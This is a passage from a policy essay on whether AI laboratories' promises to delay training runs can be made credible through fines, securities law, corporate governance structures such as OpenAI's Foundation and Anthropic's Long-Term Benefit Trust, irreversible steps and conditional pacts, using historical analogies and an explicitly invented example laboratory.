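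The hypothetical laboratory would gain $2 billion by cheating, 2,000 times a fine of $1 million. With a 25% chance of detection, the state would have to prove more than 8,000 violations to make cheating unprofitable. SB 53 doesn't settle whether each day of a forbidden run is a separate violation. If each day did count separately, the fines for a four-month run would total at most about $120 million.

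Both states had considered larger fines. An analysis for the California Legislature records that amendments cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's maximums were $10 million and $30 million until the state amended the act, nine months before it was due to take effect. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of computing power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the limits as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a training run that used $3 billion of computing power, the limits would be $300 million and $900 million. Fines of that size would still be too small to deter the laboratory, but the limits would rise as training runs became larger.

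SB 53 also makes it easy for a company to back out of a promise. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not have to give notice beforehand. It could loosen its promise, start the training run, and publish its reasons weeks later. A company can close this gap by writing a notice period into its framework. Loosening the promise without notice would then violate the framework, which the attorney general could punish.

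The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, because it penalises them for breaking written commitments but not for making vague ones. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 as evidence that companies will keep one text for the law and another "for real" when it suits them.

These statutes probably deter breaches more by exposing them than by imposing fines. If an official investigation raised the public's chance of learning about a breach from the 5% assumed earlier to 25%, the laboratory's expected loss from the 10 billion dollars in damage the public could inflict would rise to 2.5 billion dollars, enough to deter it without any fine.

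### Fines that grow with the company

The European Union's AI Act sets developers' duties itself instead of leaving them to each company's framework. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have had duties under it since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce risks that could spread across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market, which could cost the developer far more than the fine.

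The act also gives pledges some legal weight. Developers can show that they comply by following the more detailed commitments in a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The Commission takes those commitments into account when it sets a fine. If a developer offers to reduce a serious risk during discussions with the Commission, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision. A developer could use this to bind itself to wait, though none is known to have done so.

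Suppose the invented laboratory has a yearly turnover of 10 billion dollars. Its largest possible fine, at 3% of turnover, would be 300 million. Its turnover would have to be about 267 billion for the fine to reach 8 billion. A fine based on last year's turnover also lags behind a power shift, because the laboratory's gain would come from revenue it has not yet earned.

### False statements to customers and investors

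General law against deception can make a company answerable for its public statements, even if no AI law mentions them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the FTC has had much less power to recover money for a first deception. It usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can then seek penalties of about $53,000 for each violation of the order.

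The FTC accused Facebook in 2011 of breaking promises about users' privacy, and the company accepted an order in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay 5 billion dollars for violating that order. A penalty of that size would deter the invented laboratory if the chance of detection were above 40%. But the penalty would apply only if the laboratory were already under an order, so its first broken promise would cost it little.

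The White House Accord is voluntary, but the companies that signed it could still face deception cases from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Safe Harbor, a voluntary arrangement for handling Europeans' personal data. It would have a similar case against a signatory that falsely announced it had hired an outside auditor. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", or that it never aimed to convene the board committee it said it "will aim" to convene. A company that signed in good faith and later gave up may have deceived nobody, unless it went on advertising its commitment. The FTC's role is also to protect consumers, not rivals that slowed down because they believed the promise.

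Enforcement would depend on the FTC. President Trump, who signed the accord, dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. That gives the companies some reason to expect leniency, but not immunity. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the FTC was already investigating OpenAI and other developers when companies began adopting the accord.

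States can act without the FTC. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging public nuisance and violations of a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state has yet to prove this. It opened a formal investigation in September and later, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), subpoenaed the company for answers. The lawsuit came four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years.

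The California law allows penalties of up to 2,500 dollars per violation, and courts can count many violations in a single case. In 2020 a judge found about 275,000 in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic implants and fined the company 1,250 dollars for each, or 344 million dollars in total. An appeal court later reduced the total to 302 million. A penalty of 8 billion dollars would take 3.2 million violations at the maximum rate. A company with hundreds of millions of users might commit that many, though judges don't have to impose the maximum.

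Investors have stronger rights when a company sells them shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over an important falsehood in the documents for a public offering without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover at most what they paid. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic stated in its filing of 26 October that it had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its model weights. The offering raised 81 billion dollars, so claims could in theory total far more than 8 billion.

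The actual exposure is much smaller, because investors recover only what the falsehood cost them. If the invented laboratory had sold $20 billion of shares by falsely claiming that its run had not begun, and the shares fell 10% when the truth came out, its investors could claim about $2 billion. If the early start had made the company more profitable, the shares might rise instead, and the investors would have lost nothing. The filing also describes a decision Anthropic had already made, so it doesn't oblige the company to delay the next model. Its warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" mainly makes it legally safer for Anthropic to hold back, because shareholders who bought after reading it would struggle to sue over a delay.

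The table applies these rules to one breach by the invented laboratory, which has yearly revenue of $10 billion and a 25% chance of being detected.

| Source of the penalty | Largest or assumed loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 or the RAISE Act, first violation | 1 million dollars | 250,000 dollars |
| EU AI Act | 300 million | 75 million |
| FTC, first deception | Usually no fine | None |
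| FTC, breach of an existing order, at Facebook's figure | 5 billion | 1.25 billion |
| Investors' claims in the example above | 2 billion | 500 million |

All of these expected losses are smaller than the $2 billion the laboratory would gain. An order to stop the run or withdraw the model could do more than any of the fines if it came before the laboratory had secured its lead.

### Laws that governments took back

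In December 1985 the US Congress tried to bind itself to balancing the budget by passing the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act. The Act set a maximum deficit for each year, falling from 171.9 billion dollars in 1986 to zero in 1991. If forecasts showed a deficit more than 10 billion above the limit, automatic cuts would fall on defence and domestic programmes. The threat of cuts that nobody wanted was supposed to force a deal on reducing the deficit.

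The Supreme Court struck down the trigger in 1986 because it relied on an official whom Congress could remove. Congress repaired it the following year and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993. The targets applied to a forecast made at the start of the year, not to the final deficit, so the government could meet them with optimistic forecasts and shifted payment dates. By the autumn of 1990 the law required cuts of at least $85 billion in a single year. Congress abandoned the fixed targets instead, and the 1991 deficit was $269 billion.

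The law may have helped reduce the deficit, which fell from about 5% of national income in 1986 to under 3% in 1989, though economic growth accounts for part of the drop. Its main weakness was that the people it bound could amend it, and they had more reason to do so as the threatened cuts grew. A law that threatened to close a leading AI company over a minor breach would put legislators under similar pressure to weaken it.

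An executive order is easier to undo than a law. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Trump wanted a different policy and revoked the order that day, which required only his signature.

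The EU postponed some of its AI rules through ordinary legislation. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. It did not change the date for general-purpose models. The technical standards that companies needed were late, so the EU had a practical reason to wait. But companies that had spent money to be ready on time gained nothing over those that had counted on a delay, and companies will remember this before the next deadline.

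American state laws are also vulnerable to federal action. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act shortly after a White House order that sought to weaken state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Rivals estimating q for either law must therefore consider both the state and federal governments.

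### Why central banks did better

Governments have had more success in binding themselves to keep inflation low. A government that promises stable prices will later be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, so people expect inflation and demand higher wages. Many countries responded by letting a central bank set interest rates and making it hard for ministers to dismiss or instruct its governors. A government can still take the power back, but it has to do so openly and face investors' reaction.

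In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Average inflation was about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Growth and unemployment were not visibly worse in countries with more independent central banks. When Britain's government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, the long-run inflation that investors expected, as measured by bond prices, fell by roughly half a percentage point within weeks. The bank had not yet built a record under the new arrangement, so the change in the rules is the most likely cause.

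The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than it seems that central bank independence lowers inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with powerful financial sectors opposed to inflation choose independent central banks and would have had low inflation anyway. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little of the difference in inflation once they controlled for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors predicted inflation better. Turkey made its central bank independent by law in 2001, but President Erdoğan dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021, and inflation passed 80% in 2022.

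Independence seems to work where a breach is visible and somebody powerful objects to it. Statisticians publish inflation every month, and bondholders react the same day. An AI agency could have governors with long fixed terms, but no accepted monthly figure measures how dangerous a model is, and the investors who watch AI companies most closely often profit when the companies move faster. A law that required a licence for each large training run would make a breach easier to identify, because outsiders can more easily agree on whether a run had a licence than on whether a model was safe.

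Kydland and Prescott suggested another protection in 1977. Congress could set economic rules that took effect only after two years, so that nobody could change them to suit the moment. An AI law could let tighter rules take effect quickly and looser ones only after a long delay. A later Congress could repeal the delay, but rivals would see it happening.

### Amodei's principles and the charge of capture

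In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Developers would assess risks when they began training a frontier model and when they began using it internally, as well as at its release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, an internal use or a training run. Developers would have to accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would bar companies, for 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable model to build its successors, except in safety work. An agency would set capability thresholds that no company could pass without matching improvements in safety, though Diario TI notes that Amodei gave no values for them.

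The power to block training matters most for a promise to wait, because an order can stop a laboratory from earning the 2 billion dollars, while a fine would come only after it had earned them. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any reduction in companies' liability for harm.

Critics accuse the plan of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual outcome. The charge has two versions. The first is that the rules would keep out challengers. Techtrenches.dev points out that a company that has just completed an 81-billion-dollar offering can afford the overhead of testing, evaluators and waiting periods, while a laboratory trying to catch up would pay the same with far less money. If compliance cost 50 million dollars a year (an invented figure),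 it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning 50 billion and 5% at a company earning 1 billion.

Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which helps them until they approach the frontier. The speed limit also hurts the leader most, because a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of a three-month lead, while a follower without a much more capable model would have nothing to hold back. A company that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to choose that rule.

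The other version of this criticism is that the rules would approve what companies already do. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that regulators can't judge models case by case because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous one will become. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. This criticism is harder to answer because Amodei didn't specify the thresholds, which determine whether the law would ever stop anything.

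### Asking for a law as a signal

Lobbying for a law that would bind the lobbyist looks like a costly signal. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described Anthropic's proposals, and the money it intended to put behind them, as first steps "to signal our seriousness". The cost of such support depends on how much it changes the law's chance of passing. If a law would cost the invented laboratory 2 billion dollars, and its backing raises the chance of passage from 10% to 15%, the backing costs it 100 million dollars on average. If the law has no chance of passing, an insincere laboratory can praise it at no cost. If the law is weak and would displace stronger ones, backing it may be profitable.

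Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025. The endorsement helped the bill's supporters but showed little about what the company would give up, because Anthropic already published a safety policy and the bill capped fines at 1 million dollars per violation. A draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in October 2026, and that Politico obtained, is a better test because lobbyists had put their aims into legal language. The table compares the draft's terms, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes them, with the November principles.

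| Question | Draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model? | A federal judge, and only if the Commerce Department asks | Regulators |
| When? | Imminent danger of over 1 billion dollars in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people | Unacceptable risk, or capability beyond a threshold without matching safety |
| Who pays the auditors? | Companies could pay them, if the fee did not depend on the result | Not specified in detail |
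| What happens to state laws? | Federal law overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | States can go further |

The draft would also have barred every other federal agency from halting a model. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, argued that the draft might make a dangerous release even harder to stop. Hashim also judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on outside evaluators. None of the year's incidents came near the scale of harm set in the draft, so a judge might well have refused to halt the models involved.

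Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, was milder at first. In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he calls the draft "pretty reasonable" and credits it with ongoing audits and better access for auditors. He also sees a legitimate reason to limit the government's emergency powers, since a president could use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because the administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export restrictions cut off access to two of its models from 12 June until 1 July. But that worry doesn't explain why the draft overrode state laws.

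Anthropic had declared in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* treats the draft as contradicting that statement. The two are compatible if the draft counts as a strong law, which its critics deny. The company promised changes after the backlash (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The November principles may therefore reflect a real change of position or only the difference between an essay and a bill. Bullock, who approved of the essay, suspects the latter but wrote that Anthropic could easily prove him wrong. He proposed that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it.

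Supporting a strict bill will soon be a bigger commitment for AI companies, because the bill will have a better chance of passing. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, though President Trump could veto the bill. An outsider judging a company's support should check whether the bill includes the power to block training, numerical thresholds, penalties that grow with the gain from breaking the law, and a clause on state law. The outsider should also check whether the company's lobbyists ask for the same text once a committee is ready to vote on it.

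## Taking steps that cannot be undone

Bonds, audits and laws aim to make it unprofitable for the laboratory to start its training run early, but the laboratory can still do so. Burning bridges means destroying one's own ability to break a promise, so no further incentive to keep it is needed. Schelling's example was an army with a river behind it. While the bridge stands, an enemy can expect the army to retreat across it when the danger grows, so the enemy has reason to keep advancing. If the army burns the bridge, it has to stand and fight, and an enemy who knows this may call off the attack. The commander doesn't need to threaten deserters with punishment, because they have nowhere to go.

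In the test p × L > G, the commander has reduced G to zero. Few steps open to a company are that final. Usually it could restore the lost option at some cost, R, and the promise then holds when

p × L > G − R.

The laboratory pays R whether or not anyone catches it breaking the promise, so a low chance of detection doesn't weaken R's deterrent effect. Suppose R, the cost of regaining the ability to start early, is 1.5 billion dollars. The gain from breaking the promise then falls from 2 billion to 0.5 billion. With a 25% chance of detection, a penalty just above 2 billion is enough to deter the laboratory, instead of one just above 8 billion. If R is more than 2 billion, no penalty is needed.

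Burning a bridge also works well after a type shift, because new managers inherit the burned bridge. It works less well after a power shift. If an early start came to be worth 20 billion dollars, a rebuilding cost of 1.5 billion would be little deterrent, unless rebuilding also took longer than the advantage would last.

Such a step makes a promise believable if it meets three conditions. It must be irreversible, or at least slow and expensive to reverse. The other side must see it. If an army burns the bridge behind it to show that it won't retreat, an enemy who doesn't know the bridge is gone will attack as before. The step must also remove the option that matters. Burning the bridge does little to show that the army will stay if it can retreat across a shallow ford half a mile upstream.

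People in AI sometimes claim to have made an irreversible commitment when they have only announced a policy they can still change. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, recalls that the field compared Anthropic's 2023 safety policy to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens safely. One critic said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". But Ulysses had ordered his crew to ignore him if he asked for release, whereas Anthropic could replace its own policy, and did so in February 2026.

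### What an AI laboratory could give up

The table sorts the steps open to a laboratory, roughly from the hardest to undo to the easiest.

| Step | How hard it is to undo | Can rivals see it? | What the laboratory can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a model's weights | Practically impossible once strangers have copies | Yes | Start its next run at once and keep the result private |
| Delete a model's weights | Impossible for that model | Hardly, because a hidden copy leaves no trace | Train a similar model from the same data and code |
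| Grant an irrevocable licence | Hard without the holder's consent | Yes, if the contract is public | Build something that the licence doesn't cover |
| Give up a site or a supply of chips | Months or years, depending on the market | Mostly | Rent chips elsewhere |
| Put control outside the shareholders | As hard as the company's legal documents make it | Partly | Anything the new controllers allow |

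Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum, and Meta could not get them back. By publishing, a company gives up the power to keep that model to itself. This makes a promise of openness very believable, but it doesn't make a promise of caution any more believable, because the company can't withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, and anyone with a copy can strip out its safeguards.

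Deleting a model is a cautious step, but rivals have little reason to rely on it. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few disks, so the laboratory would have to prove that nobody had kept a copy. Even then, it would have the staff and methods that produced the model, and training an equivalent usually gets cheaper each year.

A licence is hard to undo because another party holds it. Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (October 2025) describes an agreement under which Microsoft keeps some commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032. Microsoft also keeps access to OpenAI's confidential research methods through 2030, or until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. Previously, OpenAI's own board would have decided whether the company had built artificial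 general intelligence, and a finding that it had would have ended the partnership. A laboratory could also use a licence to restrain itself, by irrevocably granting its rivals the right to use whatever its next training run produces. It would then gain little lead by starting the run early. However, the licence would give more companies access to a possibly dangerous model, and competition authorities might object.

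Giving up chips is the step closest to the laboratory's promise to wait, because a training run needs an enormous number of them. The laboratory could lease out its main data centre until the wait ends, under a contract it can't cancel. The tenants would notice if the chips were missing. The laboratory could still get around this by renting chips elsewhere, and R is what it would cost to find as many at short notice.

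Companies have mostly made binding commitments that make it harder to delay new models. According to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's review of the company's share prospectus, Anthropic owes around 450 billion dollars for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of it. It must pay Google 111 billion and Amazon 110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. A laboratory that pays only for the chips it uses saves money by waiting, but one with contracts like these must still pay, without the revenue that a new model would have brought in.

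### OpenAI's nonprofit

Of the measures leading AI companies use, ownership structures come closest to a step that cannot be undone. The company can still do everything it could do before, but some of the decisions belong to people who would gain little or nothing if it broke its promises.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with a cap on investors' returns. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026) gives Microsoft's cap as 100 times its initial investment, and notes that Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board. The cap was meant to reduce how much investors could gain from winning the AI race. But an initial investment of $1 billion could still return $100 billion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI were enormously successful.

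OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but the staff made it take him back by threatening to leave for Microsoft, where he and his team could have continued the same work. The board controlled the company, but what mattered was the work of its employees, who were free to leave.

A year later, OpenAI agreed to a penalty for keeping its structure. Mint reports that investors who invested $6.6 billion in late 2024 could treat the money as debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business with no cap on profits. OpenAI then proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

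OpenAI's attempt to end its nonprofit's control failed because someone outside the company had the standing to object. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, makes its attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review that lasted over a year, during which Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 both states allowed a new plan, which removed the cap on profits and made the business a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares.

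The states attached conditions. The Foundation appoints and can remove all the company's directors, who may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the Foundation to give the state 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its special rights. Neither side can end the memorandum alone.

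These terms are much harder to undo than a company policy, but the Foundation's board could still give up control of the company. The Foundation has that control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. The 21 days would let the attorney general go to court, but the memorandum gives the state no explicit veto. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' website, counts only two of the eleven who don't. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in the memorandum.

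The committee's express power over releases would come too late to stop the company from breaking a promise not to start a training run. The committee also has a general right to approve the company's actions on safety, which might cover training, but no clause mentions training runs.

The states have at least continued to scrutinize OpenAI. Delaware subpoenaed the company after the Hugging Face hack, a year after approving its restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California sued over the same attack and named the Foundation as a defendant alongside the business (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Private challengers have done worse. Elon Musk, who helped fund the original nonprofit, sued over the conversion, but in May 2026 an advisory jury cleared OpenAI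 of breaching its charitable trust (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's structure grew out of its origins as a charity, while Anthropic designed its own. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of trustees who have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the Trust could elect four of the seven directors.

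However, a large majority of investors could get rid of the trustees. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the law professor Jesse Fried and his colleague Idan Reiter call this power a "kill switch". Fried thinks it makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who can lose their positions won't go too far. But it weakens a promise of restraint, because investors would be most likely to use it when waiting had become expensive.

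Outsiders could not judge how hard it was for shareholders to override the Trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong contributor writing as loops (2026) found nothing in the pre-listing charter that let shareholders do this. Converting the Trust's special share into an ordinary one required the Trust's own consent. The override power must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published, so rivals were being asked to trust an arrangement whose terms they couldn't inspect.

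The listing changed who can overrule the trustees. On paper, the Trust still elects and removes a majority of the board, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that it directly chooses only three of the seven directors. It nominates a fourth but cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control, so the trustees can count on only three votes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive except through the board.

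The seven founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which lets them decide who fills the other three seats. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. Employees' votes on such questions are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes have already given away part of what they would gain from a breach, though they may still care a great deal about how much their charities receive.

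The founders' special share will lapse once enough of them have left, and the employees' share will lapse with it. The Trust would then have the most control over the company. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) adds that directors would serve staggered three-year terms from that point, which slows down anyone trying to take over the board. The filing also allows for the Trust's own share to end, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

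All this protects Anthropic quite well from one kind of type shift, because outside investors who want more speed can't vote in new managers. It offers much less protection if the founders change their minds, and they will be in charge during the years when they expect the race to be decided. thezvi expects their control to last until well after Anthropic foresees AI transforming the world. People who already trust the founders may find this reassuring, but the promise was meant to convince rivals who don't trust them.

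### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter know of only one earlier company, Ben & Jerry's, where a group that chose its own members could overrule investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who would choose their own successors, would control the brand's board. They could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and "brand integrity", but Unilever kept control of finances and operations.

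The two sides settled their disputes in private for about twenty years. In July 2021, the independent directors announced over Unilever's objections that they would not renew the licence of the company that made Ben & Jerry's in Israel, because they considered sales there inconsistent with the mission. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold Unilever securities. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts Unilever's loss of market value over the following months at 20 to 26 billion dollars. The dispute can't account for all of that, since Unilever also warned about rising costs in the week of the announcement. Investors also disliked its attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business, which became public the following January.

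In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the right to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors' efforts had led to the opposite of what they wanted, and Unilever had taken the only irreversible step in the affair. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business so that the directors' decisions could no longer hurt the rest of the company.

Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians who answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little, harming both the investors and the mission. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman, after which all but one of the directors left, eventually followed by leading safety researchers. Three companies are a small sample, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues instead that the weakness in the Ben & Jerry's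 case was the unchecked parent company. Either way, the directors lost because the owner still controlled another way to do what they had refused. A laboratory's board could lose in the same way if the parent company could move the chips, the weights and the staff into a sister company and train the model there.

### Why people believed South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s and had begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk, who took office in 1989, ended the programme. Workers shut the plant that enriched the uranium, took the bombs apart, melted down their cores and destroyed most of the design documents. In July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it gave up nuclear weapons and accepted international inspection.

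At first this persuaded few people, because South Africa had not admitted having built the bombs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were checking its stocks of uranium, and some foreign officials suspected that it was hiding material. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993. After that, South Africa let the inspectors visit the sites they asked to see, interview former staff and study the enrichment plant's operating records. The inspectors calculated how much weapon-grade uranium the plant could have produced and compared it with the amount in storage. They also watched workers fill in two shafts in the Kalahari desert dug for nuclear tests. The IAEA found no sign that South Africa's account was incomplete.

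The destruction made the promise hard to break, and the records made it believable. South Africa could still have reversed the step, because it kept roughly 200 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, enough for several bombs, under inspection. But using the uranium would have meant openly expelling the inspectors and rebuilding a weapons workforce.

South Africa also had less to gain than before from breaking its promise. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the bombs made it harder to end the country's isolation. Many observers suspect that the white government didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress, which was likely to win the first democratic election. If so, de Klerk was using an irreversible step to bind his successors, although they supported disarmament too.

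The evidence is the hardest part of South Africa's disarmament for an AI laboratory to reproduce. Inspectors can weigh uranium and check how much electricity the plant that made it has used, but nobody can verify how many copies of a file exist. A laboratory that wants to follow South Africa's example should therefore give up chips and buildings, which outsiders can count.

### When the promise turns out to be a mistake

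An army that has burned its bridge can't retreat if it finds that the enemy is three times as large as it thought. A bond limits the loss from a mistaken promise, because whoever posted it can break the promise and forfeit the money. Suppose the invented laboratory has promised to wait before training its next model, and attackers then begin to exploit a flaw in widely used software that only that model could find in time. Waiting would now cost 12 billion dollars (an invented figure that includes the harm to everyone else). If the laboratory had posted an 8 billion dollar bond, it could openly start training and lose the 8 billion instead. If it had destroyed its means of training the model, the full 12 billion dollar loss would be unavoidable.

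An ordinary pledge can include an exit clause, but a company that can restore an option whenever it chooses has not given it up. Any way of restoring the option must require someone else's agreement.

The simplest way to limit the risk of a commitment is to give it an expiry date. If there is a 10% chance each year that waiting becomes a mistake, the risk is 10% for a one-year commitment and about 41% for a five-year one. The choice of step matters as much as the date, because a lease on the laboratory's data centre ends by itself but deleted weights cannot be recovered. A short commitment leaves rivals worrying about what will happen when it ends. The laboratory can reassure them by renewing it early. For instance, if it extends a two-year lease by a year every January, rivals will always have at least a year's warning before the lease ends.

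An outsider can also hold a release key, which is the power to end the commitment early. For example, the lease might return the chips to the laboratory if a named person agreed that waiting had become dangerous. But one person can be bribed, mistaken or impossible to reach, so it is better to require agreement from three out of five. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing to a release, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least three wrongly agree is then about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder. If each also has an independent 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the chance that fewer than three can be reached is also about 0.9%. The errors would not be independent if the laboratory chose five friends, or if all five relied on the laboratory for their information.

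The Ben & Jerry's case shows why the key holders' instructions should be narrow. The company's directors had to protect a "social mission", and nothing stopped them from applying it to a foreign conflict. Broad missions are also easy to reword. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's legal purpose in 2021 was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later became the "long term benefit" of humanity. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, though Fried considers that less important than the states' conditions. Key holders who decided only whether a particular danger had arisen would have less room to do harm, and outsiders could tell whether they had done their job.

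The promise can also be narrow. The laboratory could give up the chips needed for its next large run and keep enough to train smaller models, including ones that look for software flaws. A mistaken promise would then do less harm. But the remaining chips might also let the laboratory break its promise. If they could complete the large run in eight months instead of four, the laboratory could still start early and take longer to finish. It should therefore keep so few chips that a run started early on them would finish no sooner than one started after the wait.

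## Making a promise conditional on what rivals do

A developer that has leased out its data centre can't keep up if its rivals race ahead. Many developers would rather keep their chips and say that they will slow down if the others do. This promise can be sincere, since a company that slows down alone may achieve little except to give its lead to a less careful rival. But it also lets an insincere company sound responsible without slowing down, as long as the others keep going.

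### A pact between two laboratories

Suppose the invented laboratory has one rival. Each can either race or pace itself, which means waiting until it has met its safety conditions. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The laboratory paces** | 3 each | Laboratory 0, rival 4 |
| **The laboratory races** | Laboratory 4, rival 0 | 1 each |

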